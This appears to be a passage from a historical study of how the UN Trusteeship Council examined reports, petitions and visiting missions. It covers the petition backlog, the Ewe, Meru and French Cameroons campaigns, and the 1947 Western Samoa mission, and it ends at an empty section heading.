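The quality of the Council's examination of annual reports depended heavily on the questions members asked. Written questions had an advantage because a special representative could look up figures before he answered. The Council later let them fall out of use and relied on oral questions, where it was more acceptable for him to reply that he did not have the figures with him. From the mid-1950s the Council produced a full report on each territory only once every three years, so an Assembly delegate who wanted a complete account might have to use one that was two years old.

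Delay weakened the whole procedure. The Council debated the Dika killings two years after they happened. Delay affected recommendations even more. The Council made its 1948 recommendations on New Guinea after 30 June of that year, too late for Australia to act on them in the period covered by its next report, as the drafting committee acknowledged in its first paragraph. Australia's report for 1948–49 was the first that could cover any action on them. The UN Trusteeship Council's *Official Records* (1950) show that the drafting committee's report on this account was on the agenda for 27 June 1950, some two years after the original recommendations. Questions to the special representative could shorten the wait, but only if members thought to ask and the representative knew the answer.

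Late reports made this worse. The United Nations digest records that in the mid-1950s only the governments of Somaliland and Western Samoa generally sent their reports on time. According to a later part of the digest, also titled *Article 88*, Australia's report on New Guinea for the year to June 1971 arrived on 23 May 1972, nearly five months past the deadline. The American report on the Pacific Islands for the same year arrived only twelve days earlier. The rules also required 400 copies of each report. The United States complied, but Australia was sending 20 to 25.

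Some of this delay was avoidable. Australia's last report on New Guinea covered the period up to 23 May 1975, and the Secretary-General received it the same day.

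## How a petition was received and decided

Petitions gave the Council information about a territory from sources other than the government administering it. Article 87(b) of the Charter provided for examining petitions "in consultation with the administering authority", so the government that a petitioner complained about normally received a copy, answered in writing and sent an official to the meeting where members discussed the complaint.

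The Council began to debate its petition rules on 31 March 1947. Its president, Francis Sayre of the United States, called the subject "uncharted ground". According to the United Nations' *Fifth Meeting* (1947), the Belgian delegate, Pierre Ryckmans, warned that without some filter anyone on earth could put any question on the Council's agenda by presenting it as a petition. The Council nevertheless started with very broad rules and spent the next ten years adding ways to sort the petitions it received.

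### What counted as a petition

Under the United Nations rules of 1956, the Council gave full treatment to petitions containing "requests, complaints and grievances seeking action by the Trusteeship Council". A petition could be a letter, a telegram, a memorandum or any other document about a trust territory or the trusteeship system. The Council examined these specific petitions individually, under what it called the established procedure. It handled other papers differently:

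- A communication gave information, or supported an earlier petition without adding anything new. It did not ask the Council to act, so members normally just received a copy.
- A general-question petition dealt with a problem on which the Council had already taken a decision or made a recommendation. Members usually took it into account when they examined the next annual report.
- An anonymous letter got the same treatment as a general-question petition, whatever its subject.
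- A "manifestly inconsequential" petition appeared only in a list, with a summary of its contents.

The Council created a separate category for petitions on general questions in 1952, after a committee pointed out that the rules turned almost any paper about a territory into a petition and that the Council's rather long procedure did not suit all of these papers. The new category saved time, but it also took in serious complaints. In 1954 the Standing Committee on Petitions, which sorted the petitions, acknowledged that prominent people and organisations used general petitions to complain about how their territory's problems were being handled. It added that an earlier Council opinion did not rule out further consideration. Its modest remedy was to have the Secretariat's working paper on each territory include an annex listing the points raised. The committee could also move a general or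 anonymous petition into the established procedure.

Under rule 81, the Council normally refused a petition against the judgment of a competent local court, or about a dispute that such a court could settle. A petitioner could still challenge a law as contrary to the Charter or the trusteeship agreement, even if the courts had already applied it. This exception was important because the administering authority controlled both the laws and the courts.

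At first the Council rarely rejected petitions as inadmissible under rule 81. According to the United Nations digest of the Council's practice, it usually examined the facts, in case part of the complaint lay outside the courts' competence, and then passed a short resolution that made no recommendation. It became stricter as the backlog grew. In early 1958 it approved a review of 1,131 waiting petitions, 1,068 of them from the French Cameroons. The review classed 547 petitions as inadmissible under rule 81, according to a later part of the digest.

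### Who could petition, and by what route

Rule 77 allowed petitions from inhabitants "or other parties", so anyone could submit one. In 1947 some petitions came from Germans and Italians who lived, or had lived, in Tanganyika. Of the nine petitions the Council decided in mid-1948, only one came from a trust territory. Inhabitants soon sent most petitions, either as individuals or through political parties, trade unions, cooperatives and tribal organisations.

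A petitioner could send a written petition to the Secretary-General, hand it to a visiting mission, or give it to the administering authority, which had to forward it promptly to New York. In 1947 some members wanted to keep the League's rule that petitions go through the government concerned, but the Council accepted all three routes. It also voted five to four to have the Secretary-General circulate petitions as soon as he received them, without waiting for the government's comments. Other members could therefore read a complaint even if the government delayed a decision on it.

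From 1952 a visiting mission could decide which of the papers it received to treat as petitions and which to treat as information for its own use. In 1955 a mission to the two Togolands received more than 200,000 communications, mostly slogans and statements of political opinion, and forwarded fewer than 100 as petitions.

### From complaint to reply

Suppose that a clerk in Tanganyika wrote to the Secretary-General in 1955 to complain that officials had dismissed him unfairly. His complaint would have gone through five stages:

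1. The Secretariat classified it as a specific petition, circulated it to Council members and sent it to the British government.
2. Britain had three months from receipt to send "complete and precise" written observations.
3. The Standing Committee on Petitions, made up of three administering and three other states, examined the complaint and the reply. It questioned a British representative and recommended a resolution.
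4. The Council voted on the resolution.
5. The Secretary-General told the clerk the result and sent him the official records of the public meetings on his case.

The three-month limit dated from 1954. In 1951 the Council had asked governments for their observations within two months where possible, but the Standing Committee found that they met this target only in exceptional cases. Some replies also lacked detail or skipped points the petitioner had raised, so members had to spend time questioning the representative. The calendar added further delay, because a petition normally went on the agenda only if the government had received it at least two months before the session. A petition that reached London in December would usually miss the January session and wait until June.

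Rule 92 entitled the administering government to send a special representative to the examination of a petition, while a petitioner needed the Council's permission to speak. The committee worked mainly from a Secretariat paper that summarised the petition, the government's observations and any other official information. A petitioner's best chance of an independent check was a visiting mission, which could investigate selected petitions on the spot.

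In 1947 the Council considered the League's method, in which one member studied each petition and proposed an answer. It decided that this suited a panel of experts but not a body of governments. Its early petition committees only sorted the papers and could not comment on their substance. After the 1949 mission to West Africa returned with 275 petitions, the Council let these committees recommend decisions, and in 1952 it created the Standing Committee. Even then, the Secretariat usually wrote the first draft of each resolution, based on the committee's discussion.

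The government's reply became so important that a government could stop a case by not sending one. In December 1957 Britain announced that it would not comment on recent petitions from members of the Union des Populations du Cameroun, a party that France had dissolved in 1955. France also refused to consider petitions from the party. As a result, the Standing Committee left 82 petitions unexamined and 28 partly unexamined in early 1958, which the Council reported to the General Assembly. In 1959 the Soviet delegate argued that a government's silence was no reason to set petitions aside. He had a good case, because Article 87 did not make a government's reply a condition for examining a petition.

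### What petitioners received

The Council settled specific petitions by resolution, and the resolutions ranged from a simple refusal to a request that the government change something:

- **No action.** In 1960 it decided that 95 specific petitions from the French Cameroons needed no further action, because the trusteeship had ended on 1 January.
- **A pointer to the government's reply.** This was a common answer. In 1956 the Standing Committee gave petitioners even less when it dealt with Cameroonian organisations that France had dissolved. It voted four to two to note France's observations and leave out its customary references to the petitioners.
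- **A pointer to the courts.** The Council told some petitioners that their dispute was for the local courts, or suggested that they appeal. The 547 petitions classed as inadmissible in 1958 met the same objection in a blunter form.
- **Attention in the annual review.** In 1949 it told petitioners who had written about forced marriage and child marriage that its questionnaire covered both subjects and that it would study the governments' answers.
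- **An inquiry.** It could ask the government to investigate and report back, or send its own people. When Samoan leaders petitioned for self-government, it had a special mission investigate in 1947 and used the mission's report to decide the petition.
- **A recommendation.** In the summer of 1956, after hearing petitioners from the French Cameroons, it adopted a resolution with recommendations to France.

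The digest describes these outcomes without counting them, but one day's voting gives some indication of how common each was. On 5 August 1959 the Council disposed of 88 petitions from Somaliland in 34 votes, according to the United Nations' *Trusteeship Council Twenty-fourth Session Official Records*. No member voted against any of the resolutions, and 24 of them passed by twelve votes to none with two abstentions. For 31 of the 34, the Council decided it needed no special information on what Italy did next, which suggests that most of the resolutions asked little or nothing of Italy.

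Even when a resolution was weak, the petitioner could gain something, because the government had normally had to give its reasons in writing and answer other states' questions about them. But this depended on careful examination, which not every petition received. At the same meeting, the Soviet delegate complained that the Standing Committee had written three reports on the 88 Somaliland petitions and only one on 740 from the Cameroons. The committee's British chairman replied that it had followed the rules.

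### Caseload and backlog

The digest's totals are easy to misread. Its figure of 1,668 petitions up to 1954 includes 261 that were anonymous or on general questions. The table for the next period, in the United Nations digest for 1955 and 1956, carries all 1,668 forward as if they were specific petitions, but counts later general and anonymous ones separately. Its main total of 2,624 is therefore 155 too low for all petitions and 261 too high for specific ones. Corrected, the figures are:

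| Period | Specific petitions | General or anonymous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 to 1954 | 1,407 | 261 | 1,668 |
| 1955 to August 1956 | 956 | 155 | 1,111 |
| Total | 2,363 | 416 | 2,779 |

The first column also includes 708 petitions of every kind that the Council decided before it separated the categories in 1952.

More than half of the 2,779 petitions came from two territories, with 772 from the French Cameroons and 720 from Somaliland. New Guinea, with over a million inhabitants, produced ten. The difference probably reflects literacy and political organisation more than the number of people with grievances, so a small number of petitions was poor evidence that a territory's inhabitants were content.

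The Council decided petitions faster in 1955 and 1956 than before, but still fell behind. At the end of 1954, 342 specific petitions were waiting. In August 1956 it carried over 219 petitions from its agenda and had just accepted another 506, picked from more than 33,000 communications from the French Cameroons. In 1957 it created a two-member Committee on Classification of Communications to do the first sorting. By August 1959 this committee had gone through 13,639 new communications and provisionally classed nearly 11,800 as general-question petitions, which needed no individual decision.

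### Petitioners' names

Petitioners normally had to reveal their identity to the government they were complaining about. A visiting mission had to give the local authority a copy of every petition it accepted, and the administering authority also received those sent to New York. This had a practical purpose, since Britain could hardly investigate a clerk's dismissal without knowing who the clerk was. But petitioners who feared reprisals from local officials had little protection.

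In 1949 the Secretariat asked the Council what to do when petitioners wanted to keep their name or complaint from the local authorities. The Council told it to first warn petitioners that these authorities would necessarily learn of any petition that went to the Council, and ask whether they wished to continue. If a petitioner still insisted on secrecy, the petition went to the committee on petitions, which could pass it to the Council without the name if it thought the subject deserved examination. The local authorities would still learn of the complaint, and the facts of a personal grievance could easily identify its author.

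An unsigned letter was safer for the petitioner but less likely to achieve anything. In 1947 some members argued that people might have good reason to hide their names, while others thought a petition by definition had to come from an identifiable person. From 1952 anonymous letters were handled with petitions on general questions, so they were usually not examined individually.

Even the Council's reply could expose a petitioner. In 1956, many of the Secretariat's letters to the dissolved Cameroonian organisations came back undelivered. France proposed writing to the individuals who had signed the petitions, and the Secretary-General did so. The signatories could now learn the result, but the letters could also identify them as people who had signed on behalf of illegal organisations.

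### Oral hearings

Petitioners could also ask to speak in person. Under rule 80, they normally had to submit a written petition first and keep to its subject. Between sessions, the Council's president could grant a hearing, but first had to ask the administering authority whether there were substantial reasons for the Council to discuss the request. If the authority thought so, the petitioner had to wait for the Council's decision.

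The Fourth Committee granted requests for hearings much more readily than the Council did. According to the digest, it granted every request about a trust territory up to the end of 1954, though in early 1955 Council members who opposed hearing an outside lawyer for a Togoland organisation argued that the Committee had not granted a similar request. The Council granted 18 of 26 requests up to mid-1954, 6 of 14 over its four regular sessions in 1955 and 1956, and 11 of 15 from 1957 to 1959.

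All six successful requests in 1955 and 1956 came from residents of trust territories and concerned general questions. The Council advised three unsuccessful petitioners from the French Cameroons to take their grievances to the next visiting mission. It refused three Cameroonian political organisations by seven votes to five, with two abstentions, because France had dissolved them. This reason was troubling because it let a government decide which of its opponents could speak against it in New York.

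Members also disagreed about petitioners who lived outside the territory. In 1958 Britain urged caution about hearing non-residents, arguing that inhabitants already had ample means of petitioning. India and the Soviet Union replied that the rules did not distinguish between residents and non-residents. The Council granted the request under discussion without opposition.

Petitioners who were granted a hearing did not always get a remedy. The Fourth Committee heard mostly political organisations on the future of whole territories, and by 1954 it had heard only two groups about local grievances. One was the Meru of Tanganyika, who had a land dispute with the government. No proposal on their case won the required two-thirds majority in the General Assembly, so the Council's earlier decision stood. The other was the Ngoa-Ekélé community of the French Cameroons. The Assembly did make recommendations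 to France on its case.

### The end of the Standing Committee

By 1961 most of the territories that had sent petitions were independent or about to become so. India suggested closing the Standing Committee because it expected fewer petitions. The Soviet delegate added that examining petitions had become "a mere formality", which often ended in a note referring the petitioner to the government's observations. He also pointed out that the committee did not meet between sessions and so was not really a standing committee. Australia thought it too optimistic to expect the full Council to handle all future petitions itself.

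The Council put off the decision but abolished the classification committee at once. In 1962, with three trust territories left and only ten petitions on hand, it adopted a British proposal to delete rule 90, and the Standing Committee ceased to exist. The full Council took over its work and, over the next four sessions, examined twenty petitions without adopting a resolution on any of them, according to the United Nations digest for those years.

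## Three petition campaigns: the Ewe, the Meru and French Cameroon

The Council designed its petition procedure for complaints it could examine one at a time, but political movements used it for larger purposes. The Ewe wanted a colonial frontier removed, the Meru wanted to keep land that Britain had set aside for European ranchers, and the main nationalist party in the French Cameroons wanted independence. These campaigns tested the right of petition more than individual complaints, such as a dispute over a clerk's dismissal, because the administering authorities had far more to lose by giving way.

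### The Ewe and the Togoland frontier

After the First World War, Britain and France divided German Togoland between them, and the new frontier ran through Ewe land. Other Ewe lived further west in the Gold Coast, a British colony. In 1947 the All-Ewe Conference, a movement with supporters in all three territories, petitioned the Council to put the Ewe under a single administration. One of its leaders, Sylvanus Olympio from French Togoland, argued the case in person that December.

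Britain and France refused to unite the territories but offered to ease the hardships the frontier caused. They set up a joint commission with African members to advise them on how to do it. The Council welcomed the offer and asked both governments to keep consulting each other and the Ewe. The petitioners had obtained a public answer from two colonial powers within months.

Their demand was also awkward for the trusteeship system. Some Ewe lived in the Gold Coast, an ordinary colony, so the Council could not recommend uniting all the Ewe without exceeding its authority. A rival proposal to unite the two Togolands was within the Council's powers, but it left out the Gold Coast Ewe and included northern peoples who were not Ewe. By 1952 the United Nations was debating both proposals under one heading, "the Ewe and Togoland unification problem". This probably helped the two governments, which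 could point out that the inhabitants disagreed about what they wanted.

UN members who disagreed about what to do could usually agree to investigate further. In March 1952, according to the United Nations' *Trusteeship Council, Tenth Session, 389th Meeting*, the Council unanimously adopted an American resolution on the Ewe problem and the next visiting mission to West Africa. Britain, France and Belgium all voted for it, though Belgium's Pierre Ryckmans doubted that the mission could finish its report in time. At the same meeting the French delegate, Pignon, opposed a General Assembly plan to give inhabitants of trust territories a part in the Council's work. He complained that some people wanted to treat the Council as a tribunal that heard the government and the governed and then gave judgment, which was close to what the Ewe had been requesting for more than four years.

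The Assembly had the problem on its agenda again on 20 December 1952, as the United Nations' *409th Plenary Meeting* (1952) records. Two years later it asked for a special mission, which France would accept only as part of a regular visit. The Council called a special session in November 1955 to discuss the mission's report, which contained conclusions on both Togolands. France commented on the report but maintained that it was not an administering authority directly concerned. In 1956 the Council was so occupied with the future of British Togoland that it reviewed ordinary conditions there but made no recommendations, according to the United Nations digest.

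By August 1956 the two Togolands together had produced more petitions than the French Cameroons, and over a third of the Togoland petitions concerned both territories. The petitioners did not get the union they had asked for. After a UN-supervised vote, British Togoland became part of Ghana, while French Togoland became independent separately. The Ewe of British Togoland and the Gold Coast now lived in one state, but an international border still separated them from the Ewe of French Togoland.

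### The Meru and their land

The Meru lived on the slopes of Mount Meru in northern Tanganyika, above a ring of land that the German colonial government had given to European settlers. In 1929 and 1930 the Meru bought back two of these farms, numbers 31 and 328, at Ngare Nanyuki. After the Second World War a judge, Mark Wilson, drew up a plan to sort African and European land into separate blocks, and the two farms fell inside a European block for ranching and dairying. The families living there were to move a few miles to Kingori, where the government laid a water pipeline and built cattle dips. The Meru were also to receive some farms that the government took back from Europeans.

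Much of the detail comes from *Meru* (1953), an unsigned letter from Tanganyika that the CIA later released. Its writer had toured the area with a British district officer and distrusted the petitioners, but also questioned the government's reasoning. The government justified the European block as a way to control cattle disease. The writer said the plan also assumed that Africans could not ranch to European standards, and pointed out that some Meru already grew coffee as well as their European neighbours did. Local British officials had opposed the scheme too.

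**The eviction.** The Meru Citizens' Union, which led the resistance, appealed to the Council in August 1951 to stop the move. The Council had no power to make a government wait while a petition was pending, and the Tanganyika government went ahead without its answer. The government had a special law passed allowing it to remove people from the two farms. Between 17 November and 12 December, its officers cleared the farms, destroyed almost 500 huts and impounded the livestock. Britain's written reply to the petition, listed as the United Nations' *Petition from representatives of the Wa-Meru Tribe concerning Tanganyika* (1952), is dated 11 January 1952. The Council took up the case on 30 June, more than six months after the families had lost their homes.

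**The Council's answer.** Kirilo Japhet, the Union's secretary, and Earle Seaton, a lawyer, travelled to New York to speak for the Meru. On 22 July the Council adopted a resolution by eight votes to one, with the Soviet Union against and Britain and El Salvador abstaining. The Council regretted that Britain had moved any Meru and that it had used force. It recommended generous compensation and proposed that governments obtain a community's collective consent before moving it in future. But it also recognised the wider scheme as "advantageous to the majority of the indigenous inhabitants" of the area, according to the text in Hansard (1952), the record of British parliamentary debates. The Council did not ask Britain to return the farms, and it encouraged the government to do more to persuade the Meru to move.

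Each side could therefore find support in the resolution. In the House of Commons the Labour member Fenner Brockway called it a "scarcely veiled rebuke", according to Hansard. The governor of Tanganyika told his Legislative Council that nothing in the resolution conflicted with existing policy.

**The hearing in the Fourth Committee.** The petitioners then tried the General Assembly, where the administering states were a small minority. The United Nations' *Fourth Committee, 287th Meeting* (1952), the record of 1 December 1952, shows what a hearing could add to a written petition. New Zealand's delegate asked why land so close to the old farms was so much worse. Japhet explained that Ngare Nanyuki lay higher up, near forest and a river, while Kingori had only uncertain rain, and tsetse flies as well. Yugoslavia's delegate asked whether any body in Tanganyika could protect the Meru's rights.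 Japhet answered that the special law prevented the courts from intervening, and that Africans had no official council where they could raise such a matter.

Japhet also disputed the description of the case, saying that the Meru had lost a much larger area, which he called the Northern Meru Reserve, around the two farms. This partly explains why the government counted 5,800 acres and about 1,500 people, while the petitioners spoke of 78,000 acres and 3,000 people. The letter-writer called the petitioners' figures false and also rejected Japhet's claim that 64 people had died from the eviction. But the British delegate, W. A. C. Mathieson, who had an interest in discrediting Japhet, told the committee that the answers he had just heard were "largely accurate".

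Mathieson argued that Britain had to develop Tanganyika as a whole. Even on the petitioners' figures, he said, the move affected very few of its roughly eight million Africans, and the scheme had taken more land from Europeans than from Africans. (The Council had also turned down a petition from a European farmer.) An agricultural survey had found that Kingori, with its new water supply, would be more productive than the old land. He ended by warning that if the Assembly passed a resolution against the scheme, Britain would have to either reverse its policy or defy the Assembly. He did not explain why the Meru, who had bought the land, had to leave it before the Council had answered their petition.

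The committee sided with the Meru and adopted a draft resolution inviting Britain to return the land. The vote was 32 to 17, with three abstentions, according to the Colonial Secretary's report to Parliament in Hansard. In the full Assembly, the draft needed two-thirds of the votes cast. The same vote there would have fallen one vote short, since two-thirds of 49 is just under 33.

The Assembly reached the case on 21 December, when it had thirteen items to finish. According to the United Nations' *410th Plenary Meeting* (1952), it decided at the start not to discuss any of them. It then rejected both the demand for the land's return and a milder text that would have expressed regret and invited Britain to consider using part of the area to train the Meru in cattle raising. The earlier Council resolution was therefore the only UN decision on the case.

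Japhet went back to the Council in July 1953. He told members that the Meru would not accept compensation and did not want to follow the violent example of some Africans in Kenya. "But I would like you to tell me what to tell my people," he said. The Council voted to note his statement.

The Meru did not recover the farms, and only one of them had claimed the compensation on offer. But the Citizens' Union had become the strongest political force among the Meru. The chief, who had reluctantly accepted the Wilson plan, resigned late in 1952. The government set up a committee of eighteen to write a new constitution for the tribe and let the Union nominate sixteen of the committee's members. In July 1953 the Meru elected a chief by secret ballot for the first time.

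The letter-writer saw the constitution as an attempt to calm the bitterness that the eviction had caused, and believed that the prospect of UN action had strengthened the Meru's resistance. If both judgments are right, the petition indirectly helped the Meru win a greater say in local government. But the eviction might have produced the same pressure without UN involvement, and the letter is not enough to separate the petition's effect from the eviction's.

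### The French Cameroons after the ban

The Union des Populations du Cameroun (UPC) campaigned for independence and for the reunification of the British and French Cameroons. Its leader, Ruben Um Nyobé, put its case to the Fourth Committee in 1952. After violent unrest in April and May 1955, France dissolved the party and organisations linked to it. When a visiting mission arrived in October, the UPC's supporters had lost their legal means of political action but could still write to the United Nations.

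They wrote on a scale that the procedure could not absorb. The mission refused to accept papers that came through the dissolved organisations, but these papers reached UN headquarters anyway, mostly in large packages. It did accept many others, which it had no time to read one by one. About 35,000 communications were waiting in New York by early 1956, according to the United Nations digest. (The same digest elsewhere puts the number at more than 33,000.)

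The Secretary-General asked the Council what to do with them, and it appointed Australia and India to go through the pile. In the summer of 1956 the Council used their findings to divide the papers as follows:

- **General problems.** It set these papers aside for its next annual review of the territory, as it did with other general-question petitions.
- **The unrest of April and May 1955.** It reaffirmed a resolution that it had already adopted on a large number of earlier petitions about the same events.
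- **Specific personal complaints.** Only 629 communications were left. The Council classed 125 as manifestly inconsequential and accepted 506 as petitions for individual examination under the established procedure.

The last two figures add up to 631, not 629, and the digest does not explain the difference. Either way, about one communication in seventy qualified for individual examination.

Some sorting was unavoidable, because a committee of six governments could not have examined 35,000 papers separately, and many of them made the same political demands. The Council's treatment of petitions about the 1955 unrest is harder to defend. It gave these petitioners an answer it had adopted for others before Australia and India had finished their work. A letter with new evidence about a particular death or arrest could easily have been overlooked in this group.

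The ban also disrupted the Council's replies, which the Secretary-General had been sending to the organisations that submitted the petitions. Once France dissolved the organisations, they no longer legally existed in the territory, and many of the letters came back to New York as undeliverable.

The ban is also why the Standing Committee on Petitions left these organisations out of its resolutions on their own petitions. Some members thought the Council could not communicate with a body that had lost its legal standing, but the rules required a recommendation on every petition.

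India supported the French proposal to write to the signatories instead, and the Secretary-General adopted it without a final decision by the Council. The Soviet delegate wanted him to return to the Council if too many of these letters also failed to arrive. The episode showed a weakness in the right of petition, because France could ban an organisation and so make it harder for the Council to hear or even answer it.

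The 1956 hearing at least led to recommendations to France, but most petitioners had gained much less by the time the trusteeship ended. By then the UPC had taken up arms and French forces had killed Um Nyobé. On 1 January 1960 the territory gained the independence the UPC had demanded, but under a government of the party's opponents.

### Whether petitioning gave inhabitants power

Historians disagree about how much such campaigns achieved. Terretta (2013) takes the more favourable view in *African Activists in Independence-Era United Nations Trust Territories*. She describes tens of thousands of petitions between 1948 and 1960, the largest collection that any single institution received during decolonisation. In her account, activists combined the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with the UN Charter and the trusteeship agreements to argue that self-determination was itself a human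 right, a "revolutionary legal strategy" for dealing with governments that would soon have to leave. Activists in Cameroon and Tanganyika also formed a strong alliance with the International League of the Rights of Man, which had official access to the United Nations.

Terretta's argument helps to explain why people kept writing when the Council's resolutions gave them so little. Few of the 35,000 communications from the French Cameroons make sense as attempts to win individual redress, but together they showed other governments that the UPC still had support after the ban. Activists also benefited from their alliance with the League, whatever the Council resolved. Still, the number of petitions is better evidence of organisation and political awareness than of influence over France or Britain.

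Heise (2024), in *Securitising Decolonisation*, gives a less hopeful account of Togoland. He treats the right of petition as a privilege that other colonised peoples did not have to the same degree. The unification movement presented its cause as a matter of security, which kept unification at the centre of UN trusteeship debates for over a decade. Yet the movement eventually fell silent without achieving unification. Heise blames "colonial distortion", and on his account Britain and France controlled the outcome despite the attention the Ewe received from the UN. He believes that this outcome allowed later secessionist conflict to develop.

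The administering authorities did not behave as if petitions were harmless, though one could argue that petitioning mainly absorbed protest by giving people an outlet and keeping their leaders busy in New York. The repeated studies of Togoland and the sorting of the Cameroonian papers offer some evidence for that argument. But Alan Burns, who represented Britain on the Council, mocked petition-writing as "a national sport in tropical Africa". Jessica Pearson's article *Defending Empire at the United Nations*, which quotes the remark, also describes how Britain, France and Belgium worked together to resist UN oversight of their colonies. In 1950 a French colonial administrator complained that France found itself both judge and defendant before the United Nations.

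The Meru case fits the absorption argument worst of all. The writer of the letter in the CIA file thought the petitioners had misled the United Nations, and complained that UN attention had deepened the conflict. In an extract in nTZ's *Meru Land Case*, the historian Thomas Spear writes that the case "rang the death knell for colonialism in Tanzania". That is a lot to attribute to one land dispute, given that independence came ten years later, but the case plausibly helped nationalists to organise. In 1952 Japhet told the Fourth Committee that the Tanganyika African Association did not yet fully represent all the tribes. Two years later the association became the party that led the country to independence.

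Togoland and Cameroon are the closest comparison. Ketzmerick-Calandrino and Heise (2025), in *Temporalities of independence and closure*, set out to explain why Togoland's path to independence was relatively peaceful and Cameroon's was violent, although the two began under similar conditions. People in both territories had the same right of petition, so that right alone cannot explain the difference. One important contrast is that Olympio's party could still contest the 1958 election in French Togoland, and won it, while the UPC remained banned. Petitioning seems to have been most useful to movements that could also organise legally at home, and the administering authority largely decided whether they could.

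## Visiting missions

Visiting missions let a few of the Council's members see a territory and hear from its inhabitants directly, instead of relying on annual reports and petitions. Each periodic mission under Article 87(c) of the Charter had four people, who toured the territories of one region, usually for about three months in all, and wrote a report on each territory.

Rule 97 of the Council's procedure let it open a special investigation when conditions in a territory made one desirable, but only in agreement with the administering authority. The authority could therefore refuse an investigation outright. It could hardly refuse a periodic visit, though it could bargain over the date, because every trusteeship agreement obliged it to facilitate such visits. In 1947 some members wanted to drop the rule because neither the Charter nor any trusteeship agreement mentioned special investigations.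 Others replied that the Council could do whatever an agreement did not forbid. The members kept the rule but left the agreements out of it. According to the United Nations digest of the Council's practice, the Council had appointed no missions under rule 97 by August 1956.

### Members and instructions

At its first session the Council considered a proposal to visit every territory every two years. Several members pointed out that the territories fell into three groups, in East Africa, West Africa and the Pacific, and that it would be cheaper to send one mission a year, to a different group each year. The Council followed the resulting three-year interval, though it never formally fixed it.

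Council members also disagreed about who should choose the people sent on a mission. Some argued that the Council should, because a mission represented the whole Council. Others answered that the Council could not make a government send a particular person. Rule 96 gave the choice to the Council, but after 1947 it picked four states, two administering and two non-administering, and confirmed the people they nominated. During a visit, mission members were responsible only to the Council.

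An early draft of the rule also stated a preference for members who were not nationals of the state whose administration they were inspecting. According to another part of the United Nations digest, the Council deleted the sentence because it considered it unnecessary and likely to offend the administering authorities. The Council still followed the principle everywhere except in Nauru. Australia governed Nauru partly on Britain's behalf, and British members helped inspect it in 1950, 1953 and 1956.

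The missions avoided using nationals of the state that administered the territory, but this did not make them independent of colonial governments. Pierre Ryckmans of Belgium, who went to Western Samoa in 1947, had been governor-general of the Belgian Congo. W. A. C. Mathieson, who defended Britain against the Meru in 1952, visited the Pacific territories the following year. Members with this background knew what to ask district officers, which was valuable on a short visit, but they were also likely to sympathise with the officers' answers.

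The Council gave visiting missions broad instructions. It told the 1951 mission to East Africa to report as fully as possible on political, economic, social and educational progress and to consider the issues raised in annual reports, petitions and the previous mission's report. The mission had to consult the local representative of the government before investigating a petition on the spot. In 1952 the Council rejected an amendment that would have required the next West African mission to check whether governments were spending more on education and public health. The majority feared that listing three or four topics would draw attention away from everything else. Missions were therefore free to follow what they found, but successive missions might not ask a government the same questions.

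### Time in the territories

By 1950 missions had visited all three regions, and the General Assembly called for longer and more flexible visits. It also asked the Council to think again about how many territories one mission should cover. A committee of the Council agreed that some stays had been too short. The figures in the two digests show an uneven response:

| Territory | First regular visit | Second | Third |
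|---|---|---|---|
| Tanganyika | 40 days (1948) | 34 days (1951) | 36 days (1954) |
| Ruanda-Urundi | 21 days (1948) | 21 days (1951) | 21 days (1954) |
| British Togoland | 8 days (1949) | 13 days (1952) | 16 days (1955) |
| French Togoland | 9 days (1949) | 22 days (1952) | 19 days (1955) |

The two Togolands got much more time than before, mostly because the United Nations wanted a study of the Ewe and unification questions. Tanganyika, the most populous trust territory, got slightly less. The 1951 mission also had to fit Somaliland into its schedule. Several delegates complained in the Assembly that the Council had not taken the recommendation seriously enough.

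In 1955 the Council sent two missions to West Africa, where one had previously covered all four territories. The second mission spent 17 days in the British Cameroons and 32 in the French Cameroons. But the Council rejected its committee's suggestion to send two missions to the Pacific. Members cited the cost and argued that people who had seen all four Pacific territories could judge each one better.

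The second argument had some merit. A special representative in New York could say that a territory was too poor or too divided to move faster, and few members could contradict him. People who had just visited a similar neighboring territory were better able to do so. The committee also denied that a visit's value depended only on its length, and recommended better planning and splitting missions into smaller groups. But all four members of a mission had to sign its report, so some delegates thought they should all have seen the same places.

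### Western Samoa, 1947

The Council's first visiting mission went to Western Samoa, whose inhabitants had asked not to be placed under trusteeship. In November 1946 more than a hundred Samoan leaders petitioned for self-government, with New Zealand as "Protector and Adviser". They also objected to the division of the Samoan islands between New Zealand and the United States. New Zealand did not show Samoan leaders its draft trusteeship agreement until two days after submitting it to the United Nations.

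New Zealand forwarded the petition and in April 1947 asked the Council to investigate on site, which the Council unanimously agreed to do. Members disagreed about whether to call the visit special or periodic, and some thought the distinction made no practical difference. The Council later called it a special mission in its report, although the digest does not list it as one under rule 97. The visit is a poor test of the Council's power to investigate because the government under investigation had requested it.

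Francis Sayre, the Council's American president, went with Ryckmans and the Chilean senator Eduardo Cruz-Coke. The anthropologist Felix Keesing advised them. They stayed about eight weeks in a territory of some 72,000 people, far longer than any later mission spent in the much larger Togolands. According to the United Nations (1947) mission report, they questioned officials and Samoan leaders, made a short trip to Tonga to study the model named in the petition, and spent ten days touring the outlying districts by car, boat and canoe and on foot. They heard some witnesses in public and many in private.

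Speakers in every district except Falealili publicly presented the Samoans as united behind immediate self-government. But in private meetings, a number of Samoans and many Europeans told the mission that a large share of the people, perhaps a majority, wanted self-government, though not yet. The mission noted that several of these Samoan witnesses had ties to the administration, which limited the value of their evidence. However, it also learned that Samoan custom required people to give way in public once their leaders had announced a collective decision. Falealili's three representatives had signed the petition, and in July they joined other local leaders in asking for a period of education before self-government.

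The members disagreed about how many people held such doubts, but agreed that the opposition was politically negligible and concerned only the timing. The Council could not have learned this from a petition or an annual report.

The mission found that the Samoans could not yet run a modern government without outside help, and cited their lack of secondary education and of experience in senior posts. It nevertheless concluded that the risks were "greater if much is withheld than if much is given". It recommended:

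- a Government of Western Samoa, with a council of state made up of a New Zealand high commissioner and three Samoan high chiefs;
- a wider share for Samoans in making laws, subject to the high commissioner's veto;
- continued New Zealand control of the constitution, defence, external relations and currency.

Two days before the mission left, New Zealand announced plans that closely matched these recommendations. New Zealand already knew roughly what the mission would recommend. The formal route through the Council and the Assembly would have delayed reform by up to two years, so the mission had informally told both New Zealand and the Samoan leaders what it was thinking. It acted partly as a go-between, a role its instructions did not mention. New Zealand had been considering reforms before the mission arrived, however, so the visit probably did more to shape and speed up the changes than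 to cause them.

### Tanganyika, 1954

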